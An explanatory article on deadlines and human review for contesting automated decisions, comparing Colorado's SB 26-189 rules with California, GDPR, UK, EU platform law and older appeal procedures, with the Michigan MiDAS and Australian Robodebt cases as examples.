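# Deadlines for Contesting Automated Decisions and the Training of Human Reviewers

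## What are an appeal deadline and a human review?

Companies and public bodies use computer systems to help decide who gets a home, a loan, a job or a benefit. The system produces an automated recommendation, which may be a score, a ranking, a classification or a proposed outcome for a particular person. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) then makes a decision. The decision is an adverse outcome if it denies, ends or reduces something the person sought or had, or offers it on worse terms. Many laws allow the person to contest an adverse outcome and have a human look at the case again. An appeal deadline limits how long either side may take to complete a step in that process. A human review is an examination of the case by a person who can change the result.

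Whether an appeal can correct a mistake depends largely on whether the person who objects and the organisation that has to answer both have a reasonable amount of time, and on whether the reviewer knows enough to recognise a wrong output. These conditions are hard to separate in practice, since even an expert reviewer can do little if nobody had time to collect the evidence.

### One tenant's case

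The Colorado Department of Law (2026) drafted an example in August 2026 for its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which fill in the details of a new state law on automated decisions. A property management company is deciding which leases to renew among low-income residents who receive no housing subsidy. It uses a system that predicts whether each resident will pay the rent, based on factors including rent payments and violations of the rental agreement. The system predicts that one tenant will not pay, so the company declines to renew her lease.

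She asks for the data behind the decision and finds that the record is incomplete. It lists violations but omits that an investigation into some of them found her not at fault. She asks for a human review, explains why, and sends proof of the findings.

The department adopted a later version of the rules on 19 November, as Staney (2026) reported in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

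### The periods in an appeal

In everyday speech the tenant has "a deadline". In fact her case contains at least five periods, most of which bind the company.

The time to give notice runs from the company's decision to the moment it tells her. Until then, she does not know there is anything to contest. Under the August draft, the company has given notice once it sends the message to her last known postal or e-mail address, even if she never opens it. The notice must state the principal reasons for the outcome, the roles of the system and any human reviewers, and any date on which the outcome takes effect. She can use that date to work out how long she has before she must leave.

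Reasons and data can arrive separately, so supplying them needs its own deadline. The Colorado draft puts the reasons in the notice but requires the tenant to request the data. In her case the data mattered, because a notice that gave "history of rental agreement violations" as the reason would have been accurate but would not have shown her that the findings in her favour were missing.

The filing window is the time she has to contest the decision. Under a strict rule, she can't contest it after the window closes, however good her evidence is. Before then she has to open the letter, understand it, request the data, notice the omission, track down the findings and write her objection. If the window opens with the notice and lasts 30 days, and the company takes the 45 days it is allowed to supply the data, she has to file before she can know what went wrong. The Colorado draft avoids this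 problem because it sets no filing window. But her lease still ends on a particular day, and that day may be her deadline in practice.

Once she has filed, the company has a short time to acknowledge the appeal by confirming that it received the request and explaining how it will handle it. The acknowledgement doesn't decide anything about her lease, but it makes it hard for the company to claim later that she never appealed. If she hears nothing by the end of the period, she knows to send the request again.

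The response deadline is the time the company has to complete the review and give her an answer. It usually starts when the request arrives, so it includes the time for acknowledgement. A duty to "respond" within a given time, unlike a duty to finish the review, might allow a letter that promises an answer later.

Under the August draft, the company could take 30 days to notify the tenant, 45 to hand over her data and 45 to finish the review. That is 120 days in total, not counting any time she needed herself.

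### What a stay does

A stay suspends the adverse outcome while the appeal is pending. In the tenant's case, the company would leave her lease running until the reviewer answers. Filing an appeal does not automatically bring a stay; a rule or the company has to provide for one.

Suppose her lease ends 30 days after she files and the company has 45 days to respond. If the company takes all 45 days, she will have moved out about two weeks before the answer comes, even if the reviewer agrees with her on every point. Another household may be living in the flat by then, so a reversal would correct the record but might not get her home back.

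Under the Colorado draft, the company had to stay the outcome "where possible" while it corrected wrong data and while a human reviewed the decision. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, objected that the stay went beyond the powers the legislature had given the department, and asked the department to remove or narrow the requirement. A stay also has a practical drawback, because the landlord keeps a tenant who it believes will not pay until the review ends. But it shifts a good part of the burden of a slow review from the tenant to the company, which gives the company a reason to hurry.

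A stay also works better for people who already have something than for people who are applying for it. The company can extend the tenant's lease, but an applicant it turned away has no lease to extend. The nearest equivalent would be to hold a flat empty until the review is over, and the words "where possible" would probably allow a landlord to refuse that.

### The first-line reviewer and the appeal reviewer

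"Human review" can refer to two jobs. A first-line reviewer checks the system's recommendation before the company makes its decision. In the tenant's case, this would be an employee who looks at the prediction before the letter goes out. An appeal reviewer reconsiders the decision after the tenant has contested it. The same employee might do both jobs, though the Colorado draft calls for someone new on appeal where feasible. But a reviewer sees different material in each job and can correct different mistakes.

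The first-line reviewer can catch errors that show in the file, such as another tenant's missed payments or a violation listed twice. Mistakes are easy to correct at this stage because nobody has lost anything yet and nobody needs a stay. The first-line reviewer can also help people who would never appeal, provided that the company has someone check every case. But this reviewer cannot weigh evidence that is not in the file. In the Colorado example, it is unclear who investigated the alleged violations. If the management company did, an employee who looked beyond the file could have found the result, but if somebody else did, the tenant may have had the only copy.

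The appeal reviewer has the copy she sent. Under the draft, the reviewer first works out what kind of review could change the outcome. Running the system again would not change it, because the system would still have no information about the findings in her favour. The reviewer has to read the primary evidence, meaning the original documents and facts of the case rather than the system's summary or score.

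The department also considered a version of the case in which that approach would not be enough. All the data is correct, the tenant has no violations, and she has always paid in full and on time, yet the system still predicts that she will not pay. The reviewer, who understands how the system should behave, suspects a malfunction and concludes that someone must examine the system. If the company can repair the system, it does so and makes the decision again. If not, the reviewer assesses the tenant's evidence from scratch.

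The two versions of the story call for different kinds of knowledge. A reviewer needs subject knowledge to deal with the missing findings. This means understanding the field in which the company is deciding, including what a violation is, what an investigation can establish, and how much a finding of no fault should count. To suspect the malfunction, a reviewer needs system knowledge, which even a housing officer with thirty years' experience may lack. This means understanding what the system uses, what its developers built it for, and how and when it fails.

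Appeal reviewers see only the cases that people contest. Other residents in the same group may also have been cleared of violations, but if they do not appeal, their outcomes stand unless the company decides to review them. A reviewer who can change the decision in a case also may not be able to change the policy behind it. In another of the department's examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without considering whether the threshold is sensible.

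Even if the tenant can have her data corrected, she may still need a human reviewer. The Colorado law lets people correct inaccurate facts but not opinions, predictions or scores, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals. The tenant can use this right to dispute an entry in her record, but to challenge the prediction itself she needs someone with the authority to set it aside.

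### Why it matters whether a decision was "solely automated"

All of this assumes that the tenant has a right to contest the decision. In some legal systems, that depends on whether a human took part in making it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main data protection law, and Britain kept its own version after leaving. Article 22 gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The right covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. This limit presumably exists because someone whose case a human has already judged does not need special protection from a machine's judgement.

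A deployer can take a decision outside Article 22 by adding a human. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, explains that because the article restricts solely automated decisions, organisations have had reason to design a significant human element into the process. Where the human really considers the case, the law is arguably working as intended. But if an employee merely clicks "approve" beneath the tenant's score, and that click is enough to take the decision outside the article, the tenant loses her right to contest it under Article 22 without having received a real review.

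Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Under this test, a token check does not remove the tenant's right to contest the decision. But the company is the first to classify its own process, and the tenant did not see the review. A letter saying that an officer reviewed her case looks the same whether the officer spent an hour on it or a few seconds. If the company refuses her appeal because an officer was involved, she has to persuade a regulator or a court that the check was empty before she can get the review that might have shown it. She may have other routes, such as the general right to object to some uses of personal data, but they do not give her a right to contest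 this particular decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act also lifts the restrictions on most solely automated decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health data. Shoosmiths expects deployers to lose their incentive to add a human where the restrictions are lifted. That seems only partly right, because people keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, and these rights still apply only to solely automated decisions. A deployer that wants to avoid handling appeals therefore still has a reason to involve a human.

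Colorado's law, by contrast, covers any system whose output "materially influences" a decision, so the tenant keeps her rights even though someone at the company made the final choice. According to Staney, the adopted rules presume that a score materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. The deployer, which holds the records, may rebut this presumption with evidence but bears the burden of proof.

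### Rubber-stamping, automation bias and the override rate

Rubber-stamping is approving the system's output without examining the case. It can have many causes, including a heavy workload or a manager who frowns on disagreement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, and it can affect a conscientious reviewer. If the appeal reviewer reads the findings in the tenant's favour, understands them, and still confirms the outcome because the system "must have had its reasons", that is automation bias but not rubber-stamping, because the reviewer examined the case. A first-line reviewer who followed the score because the findings were missing from the file showed neither fault, and the remedy is to include the findings in the file.

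The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate but is an ambiguous measure of whether review is real. The October draft of Colorado's rules included consistency between an output and a decision as one condition for presuming that the output had influenced the decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the system on independent grounds. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone does not prove rubber-stamping, but it does not prove independent judgement either.

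The override rate does not measure how many recommendations were wrong. Suppose reviewers change 20 recommendations out of 1,000, an override rate of 2 per cent. If those 20 were the system's only mistakes, the reviewers caught them all. If the system made 200 mistakes, at least 180 people received a wrong decision that a reviewer had approved.

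## What deadlines do current laws set?

Most laws on automated decisions set a deadline for the deployer but let the person object at any time. Older laws on decisions by public bodies usually set a deadline for the person as well, and Britain's procedure for reconsidering benefit decisions sets one only for the person.

The table compares Colorado's rules with five other sets of rules for automated decisions: California's privacy regulations, the GDPR, British data protection law as amended in 2025, the EU's Platform Work Directive (which covers couriers, drivers and others who get work through an app) and the EU's Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts). The last three rows are older procedures written without AI in mind. "None" means the law sets no fixed period or makes no such provision. Days are calendar days unless marked otherwise.

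| Law | Notice | Filing window | Acknowledgement | Response deadline | Extension | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, rules under SB 26-189 | 30 days after the decision; further information 15 days after a request | None in the August draft | 10 days | 45 days | None reported | "Where possible" in the August draft |
| California, automated-decision regulations | Before use; details of the decision on request | None | 10 business days | 45 days | 45 more days | None |
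| EU, GDPR Article 12(3) | When the deployer collects the data; none after the decision | None | None | One month | Two more months | None |
| UK, after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about the decision, with no fixed period | None | 30 days for a complaint; none for a review request | One month | Two more months | None |
| EU, Platform Work Directive | By the day the decision takes effect | None | None | Two weeks | None | None |
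| EU, Digital Services Act: complaint to the platform | By the day the restriction starts | At least six months | None | "Timely" | None | None |
| EU, Digital Services Act: outside dispute body | None | None | None | 90 days | 90 more days for highly complex disputes | None |
| US, credit-report disputes | With the adverse decision, no fixed period | None | None | 30 days | 15 more days if the person sends new information | None |
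| UK, benefit reconsideration | In the decision letter | One month | None | None | Up to 12 more months for the person, with good reason | None |
| Netherlands, administrative objection | With the decision | Six weeks | Required, no fixed period | Six weeks, or 12 with an advisory committee | Six more weeks | None automatic; a court can order one |

### Colorado's four deadlines

SB 26-189 replaced a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. Staney reports four deadlines in the rules the state adopted in November. A deployer has 30 days to send a notice explaining its system's part in an adverse outcome, 15 days to answer a request for further information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review, and 45 days to finish the review. If a landlord refuses to renew a lease on 1 January 2027, the notice is due by 31 January. If the tenant asks for a review that day, the landlord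 has to confirm the request by 10 February and finish the review by 17 March.

The 15-day period changed little during drafting, at least for people who ask in writing. In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed that anyone who followed a link or phoned should immediately get basic facts about the system, such as its name, developer and data sources. Anyone who wrote in would get them within ten business days, normally 14 calendar days.

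The October draft also gave deployers that did not hold the relevant data themselves 15 days to send the person a list of every third party that did. Crenshaw objected that no deployer could track every upstream vendor that quickly, and asked for the 45 days the draft already allowed for other data requests. The objection has some force, since tracing a chain of data brokers takes longer than naming a piece of software. But under the Chamber's proposal, a tenant could wait more than six weeks just to find out whom to ask for the data.

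All four deadlines bind the deployer. Staney mentions no filing window in the adopted rules, and the August draft had none, so a tenant could in principle ask for a review months after the notice. She might still lose the review by waiting, because the law entitles her to one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, a deployer had to weigh the harm, whether anyone could still reverse it, the cost of the review, the value of looking at the primary evidence, its own size and the supply of qualified reviewers. The law firm Seyfarth notes that no single factor is decisive. A landlord who has already let the flat to someone else could argue that a review would now achieve little.

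The draft presumed that a review was reasonable where the harm was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", such as the loss of a home in the department's own example. In that example, the landlord could rebut the presumption only with evidence that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. The adopted rules also set out when a company may decline a review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so the deadlines can apply to decisions about existing accounts as well as new applications.

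It is less clear whether the adopted rules keep the draft's stay, which SIFMA opposed. Staney's list of the deployer's obligations under those rules does not include one. Anyone whose case depends on the stay can check the department's redline of 18 November, which marks the last changes to the text.

### When Colorado can enforce them

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). A separate Colorado law on AI in health insurance coverage decisions takes effect the same day (National Law Review).

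The attorney general's office filed its first draft of the rules on 11 August and planned to circulate a revision by 23 September, but the revision is dated 6 October. The public hearing followed on 26 October, and the office adopted the rules on 19 November. That left deployers 43 days to prepare, slightly less than they will have for a single review. Crenshaw had asked for at least twelve months. Staney describes the adopted rules as "not yet final". Under Colorado's administrative procedure law, an agency still has to file and publish its rules after adopting them.

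The larger obstacle is a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the 2024 law. The US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. They argued that the law violated developers' freedom of speech by forcing them to build in the state's views on diversity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Their argument was about duties to prevent discrimination, not appeal deadlines. With legislators likely to rewrite the law, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause the case. In their motion, they noted that Weiser did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until the rulemaking was over, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*.

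A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after "final adoption" of the rules to request a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. If the 19 November adoption counts as final, xAI has to file by 17 December. If the period starts only when the rules become final in Staney's sense, xAI has longer. Either way, a ruling before 1 January looks unlikely, because the state has to answer the motion and the judge has to consider it.

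Weiser may not open an investigation or seek a penalty until 14 days after that ruling. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. Deployers still have to meet the deadlines from 1 January because the order does not suspend the law.

But even after the order's protected period ends, Weiser cannot pursue violations that occurred during it. Suppose the landlord never answers the tenant's request, the 45 days run out on 17 March, and the judge rules on 1 April. The protected period then ends on 15 April, so Weiser cannot pursue the missed deadline later. He might argue that continued silence after 15 April is a new violation, though the order does not settle that.

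Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and it gives the tenant no new right to sue, as Staney points out. Once enforcement begins, a deployer has 60 days to cure a violation. A landlord who missed the deadline for a review could presumably cure the violation by finishing the review, so the tenant might get her answer more than 105 days after she asked, and the landlord might pay nothing.

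The department also said in October that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while deployers adjusted. Crenshaw complained, correctly, that such a promise does not bind the attorney general. Tenants have a different reason to worry, since a landlord who takes 60 days to complete a review because one employee has too many files is probably committing neither an egregious nor an intentional violation.

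### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's privacy agency announced in September 2025 that the state had approved its regulations, the National Law Review reported. The part on automated decisions applies from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. A business that receives an appeal has ten business days to confirm receipt and 45 calendar days to respond. It can take up to 90 calendar days in total if it explains the delay to the person within the first 45.

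Many people will never use this deadline. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business can either offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision or let people opt out of the automated process. If someone opts out after the system has started on their case, the business must stop using it on them within 15 business days. Some systems that assess applicants for jobs or courses are exempt from both duties if they work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully. A rejected job applicant may therefore have the right to a review within 45 days in Denver but no right to an appeal in Los Angeles.

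California also differs in requiring notice before a business uses the system. The notice has to explain the system, including the role of any human and the alternative process for people who opt out. After the decision, a person who wants to know how the system reached its output has to ask, and the business again has 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. If a tenant waits for that explanation before she appeals, the two steps could take 90 days, or 180 if the business extends both.

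The regulations also cover fewer deployers. A landlord with annual revenue below about $28 million is exempt unless it handles data on at least 100,000 people or households or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data. A large landlord is also exempt if a qualified employee analyses the output along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision, because the system does not "substantially replace" human judgement. Colorado has no exemption by size and covers systems that only assist human judgement.

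### One month in the EU and Britain

Article 12(3) of the GDPR gives a deployer one month from receipt to respond to nearly every request people can make about their data, including requests for a copy of a file or for a human to reconsider a decision under Article 22. The deployer can add two months where the "complexity and number of the requests" make this necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension, with reasons, within the first month. Britain's data protection regulator interprets "number" as several requests from the same person. Otherwise, a deployer could use its own backlog of appeals to justify further delay.

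By the end of the month, the deployer must give the person "information on action taken", which is a less definite duty than Colorado's. A deployer that has opened a review and says so could claim to have complied, although the better reading is surely that the "action" is the review itself, since that is what the person asked for. If the deployer refuses to act, it must say why within the same month and explain how to complain to a regulator or go to court.

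The GDPR also has no equivalent of Colorado's 30-day notice. Deployers have to tell people about solely automated decisions around the time they collect the data, which may be years before the decision. The refusal letter does not have to mention an automated system. A tenant in Lyon who suspects that her refusal was automated may have to request her data first and then file a second request to contest the decision. The deployer has a month to answer each request, so the two together can take up to two months, or six if it extends both deadlines.

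Contesting an automated decision does not suspend it. A person who disputes the accuracy of data can require the deployer to restrict its use of that data while the deployer checks it, but this also does not suspend a decision already made.

In Britain, the parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. Deployers must tell people about a solely automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Parliament set no deadlines for these safeguards, so the general rule of one month, extendable by two more, still seems to govern a request for review. The Act also lets a deployer pause the deadline on some requests for data while it waits for the person to clarify what they want.

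A separate part of the Act gives people a right to complain to the deployer about how it handles their data. The deployer has 30 days to acknowledge the complaint and must then act "without undue delay". So a tenant who heads her letter "complaint" might have only an acknowledgement by the time the law would have required an answer to a "request for human intervention". A careful deployer would look at what she asked for and apply the shorter period, but "request for human intervention" is the safer heading.

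### Two weeks for platform workers, six months for platform users

The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps, sets the shortest response deadline in the table. A company that suspends a courier's account or refuses to pay for a job with the help of an automated system must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The courier can then ask for a review, and the company has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

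The directive covers decisions that a system "supported" as well as those it made alone, so a company cannot avoid the two-week deadline by having an employee approve a suspension. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a courier in a country that missed that date generally cannot enforce the two-week deadline against a platform until the national law takes effect.

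Under the Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain after a platform informs them that it has restricted their post or account. The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely" manner, which the Act doesn't define, and may not decide it by automated means alone.

A deadline without a fixed number of days allows for the very different difficulty of the complaints platforms receive. A reviewer who can see in a minute that a system mistook a breast-cancer leaflet for pornography shouldn't have 45 days to say so, and a fixed maximum easily becomes the normal time. But without a number, users can't tell when the platform is late, and regulators have to argue about each delay. The GDPR avoids this problem by requiring an answer "without undue delay" and in any event within a month.

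The user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This body has 90 days from receiving the complaint to reach a decision and can take 90 more if the dispute is highly complex, so a user could wait 180 days. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but the decision does not bind it.

### Three older procedures

In the United States, federal law lets people dispute errors in their credit reports and in the tenant-screening reports that many landlords buy. The reporting agency has five business days to pass the dispute to whoever supplied the information and 30 days in total to investigate. If the person sends relevant new information during that time, the agency may take 15 more days. Someone who finds a helpful document in the third week therefore has to decide whether sending it is worth a possible delay. The procedure corrects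 only the report, and a landlord who relied on the old version has no duty under this law to reconsider the decision.

In Britain, someone who disagrees with a decision on most benefits has one month to ask the government to look at it again. This step, called mandatory reconsideration, is usually required before going to a tribunal. The government has no statutory deadline for its answer. The claimant's deadline can be extended in two ways. An official can accept a request up to 12 months late if special circumstances prevented the claimant from meeting the deadline, though longer delays require more compelling reasons. And if the claimant asks within the month for a written statement of reasons, the deadline moves to 14 days after the month ends, or 14 days after the statement arrives if that is later.

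Under Dutch law, a person has six weeks to object to a decision by a public body, starting the day after the body sends or publishes it. Once those six weeks end, the body has six weeks to decide on the objection, or 12 if it consults an advisory committee, and it can postpone the decision by another six. Somebody who objects on the first day may therefore wait 12 weeks for a decision that is still on time, and up to about 24 with a committee and a postponement. The body's period probably starts this late because several people can object to one decision, such as a building permit, and the body should hear them all together. When a decision affects only one benefit claimant, waiting for the objection period to end just wastes time.

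### Why some laws limit the person

A filing deadline makes a decision final if nobody contests it in time. Public bodies have budgets to settle, and other people rely on their decisions, so everyone needs to know within a few weeks whether a decision is final. This explains the Dutch and British deadlines fairly well, although the British government has no time limit for reconsidering a decision, so a contested one can remain unsettled indefinitely.

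Most of the laws on automated decisions grew out of privacy law, where a right to see or correct data lasts as long as somebody holds the data, and an error in a file does not become acceptable with age. Legislators who added a right to human review to such laws therefore had no filing window to copy. The lack of a deadline favours the person contesting a decision, but it leaves the deployer without a date after which it can safely close a case. Colorado's test of commercial reasonableness may end up partly serving as a deadline, though a less predictable one, because the person finds out only after filing that the request came too late to be worth a review.

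The Digital Services Act compromises between these approaches by requiring platforms to accept complaints for at least six months. Platforms can accept later complaints, but they can't shorten the period in their terms of service.

### Why the numbers differ

Some of these deadlines appear to come from earlier privacy rules. Colorado's and California's general privacy laws already gave companies 45 days to answer requests about data, and both states now use the same period for reviewing a decision. Familiar periods are easier for companies to follow, which is why Crenshaw wanted the 15-day limit to match. But finding and copying a person's data is a different job from judging whether a landlord should have renewed a tenant's lease. A period that suits data requests may be too long for a simple review, or too short for one that requires an audit of the system.

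Deadlines vary partly because some reviews involve more steps. A credit reporting agency has to contact the bank or shop that supplied an entry and wait for a reply, while a delivery company usually holds the courier's whole record itself. Urgency matters too, because a suspended courier loses income every day. Bargaining also influenced the deadline in the Platform Work Directive. In 2021 the European Commission proposed one week, or two for small and medium-sized companies, and the final text gives every company two weeks.

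A deadline's force also depends less on its length than on what happens when the deployer misses it. Under the GDPR and Colorado law, the adverse outcome stays in place, and the person has to get a regulator to take up the case or, in the EU, go to court. Under Dutch law, a person can send a late public body a formal notice, and if two more weeks pass without a decision, the body owes a daily penalty for up to 42 days. American credit law favours the person more, because an agency that can't verify a disputed entry within its 30-day deadline has to delete it.

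## How long do people need to file an appeal?

Someone who has all the documents can write an objection in an evening, but reaching that point may take her months, much of it spent waiting for the deployer. She has to receive the notice, understand it, learn that a computer system was involved, obtain the reasons and the data, gather evidence and perhaps find someone to help. Most of these steps have to happen in order, since she can't look for proof that an entry is wrong until she has seen it.

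### The tenant's calendar

In the earlier example, a Colorado landlord refused to renew a tenant's lease because its records omitted the findings in her favour. The August draft allowed the landlord 30 days to send the notice and 45 to supply the data. Suppose the landlord uses all of that time, the tenant requests the data on the day the notice arrives, and she has a hypothetical 30 days to file an appeal.

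| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The landlord decides not to renew the lease |
| 30 | The notice arrives and she requests her data; a window counted from the decision closes |
| 60 | A window counted from the notice closes |
| 75 | The data is due |
| 105 | A window counted from the arrival of the reasons and data closes |

If the deadline is counted from the decision, it falls on the day the tenant first hears of the decision. If it is counted from the notice, it falls 15 days before the landlord has to hand over the record with the gap in it. She could file an objection without evidence on day 59 and send the evidence later, as a lawyer would probably advise. But a tenant without a lawyer may not know that she can do this, and the reviewer might decide before the evidence arrives.

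If the 30-day window starts when she has both the reasons and the data, she has until day 105 to appeal and has the record for all 30 days. The landlord also has a reason to hurry, since each day it delays sending the data postpones the day it can close the case. A landlord that sent the notice and the data together on day 5 could close the case on day 35. The rule would need a limit for people who never ask for their data. One solution is to require them to request it within 30 days of the notice, much as British benefit claimants have to ask for written reasons within their first month.

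Even 30 days with the data may be too short. If another organisation investigated the violations and takes 45 days to send her its findings, she will have them on day 120. Waiting three weeks for a legal clinic's first available appointment would also use up most of the 30 days.

The reasons also have to be specific enough to act on before the appeal period starts. Kerry Thornhill, who commented on Colorado's October draft, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An employer that tells a rejected applicant only that it considered "employment information" has given her nothing to investigate. If it tells her that it counted four months of relevant experience against a minimum of twelve, she can check the record and how the employer applied the criterion.

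### Michigan's missed notices

Michigan's appeal schedule was close to the worst possible between October 2013 and August 2015, when its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for benefit fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages their employers reported. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the system spread it evenly over 13 weeks, so a claimant could appear to have earned money in weeks when she had no work.

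When the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if she used paper. If she missed that deadline, the system entered a finding of fraud by default, and she then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount and interest of one per cent a month. It could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

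Many people never saw the letters. The system searched up to six years back, so it often accused people who had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in to their benefit accounts. Those who had chosen electronic correspondence got an email that asked them to check the account but didn't mention fraud. Paper letters went to the last known address, and the agency kept using that address even after the post office returned them. The state auditor found that the agency's poor notices kept people from appealing in time, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

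Teddy Broe collected unemployment benefits in 2013. In July 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ruled against him and sent the decision to an online account he no longer used, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He had 30 days to appeal but didn't write to object until April 2015, about eight months after the deadline, when he already owed more than $8,000. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late. In November it reconsidered, decided in his favour and later returned the money.

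Even people who opened the letters could have trouble understanding them. On a single day in May 2014, the agency issued six documents about Lillian Scott under four case numbers. The one that accused her of fraud did not identify what she had done. The agency argued that she could have worked it out from the whole package, but the Michigan Court of Appeals disagreed in *Scott v Dep't of Labor & Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Ins Agency* (2023). It saw "no material distinction" between receiving no notice and receiving one without adequate reasons, and gave her a new 30 days to contest the fraud finding. This was in substance the day-105 rule, though she got it nine years after the decision.

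In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court took a less critical view of the notices and ruled in 2023 for two of the agency's supervisors. It found that each of the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance of a hearing before the agency took any money. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, only that no earlier case clearly forbade them. The first plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, denied knowing about the accusation, but records showed that someone had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud. So a missed deadline is not always the deployer's fault, although an accusation that goes unread through 22 visits to an account has not been communicated clearly.

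### Robodebt and the lost payslips

In Australia, many people who received the letter could not find the evidence. In 2015, the government began a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. From the start, some people therefore needed records about five years old.

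People needed records of their fortnightly earnings because of a method called income averaging. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads his income over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each, so he seems to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight he claimed and to owe the benefit back. His annual income is correct, so to disprove the debt he has to show what he earned each fortnight.

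Before Robodebt, officials who suspected an overpayment examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Under the scheme, officials left recipients to supply the details, according to passages of the commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* summarises evidence that the benefits office refused to review debts without bank statements or payslips. Some recipients had moved or no longer checked their online inbox, as in Michigan. Others could not respond because of disability or distress. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, raised against about 433,000 people.

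A longer filing window would have given these people more time to search, but it could not have helped them recover a payslip from an employer that had closed. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reported that the commission recommended restoring a six-year limit on debt recovery. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations at least in principle. The limit would help with the oldest debts, but many of the records were less than six years old when the letters went out, so it matters more who has to produce them. An employer or a tax office can often retrieve records in a day, even if a former shop assistant threw away their own copies years ago.

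### How many people appeal, and how many win

Few people appeal even when they have plenty of time. The best recent figures come from American health insurance, where the research organisation KFF compiles data that insurers must report. The data covers all refusals, whether or not a computer system was involved.

| Plans and type of refusal | Year | Share appealed | Appeals that changed the decision |
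|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, payment after treatment | 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment | 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, approval before treatment | 2025 | Not published | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, approval before treatment | 2025 | Not published | 43% |

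In 2024, insurers offering Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov, refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or roughly three in every thousand (KFF, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, 2026). Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run mainly for people over 65, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior approval. Of these refusals, 11.5 per cent were appealed, and more than four in five appeals succeeded at least partly (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026).

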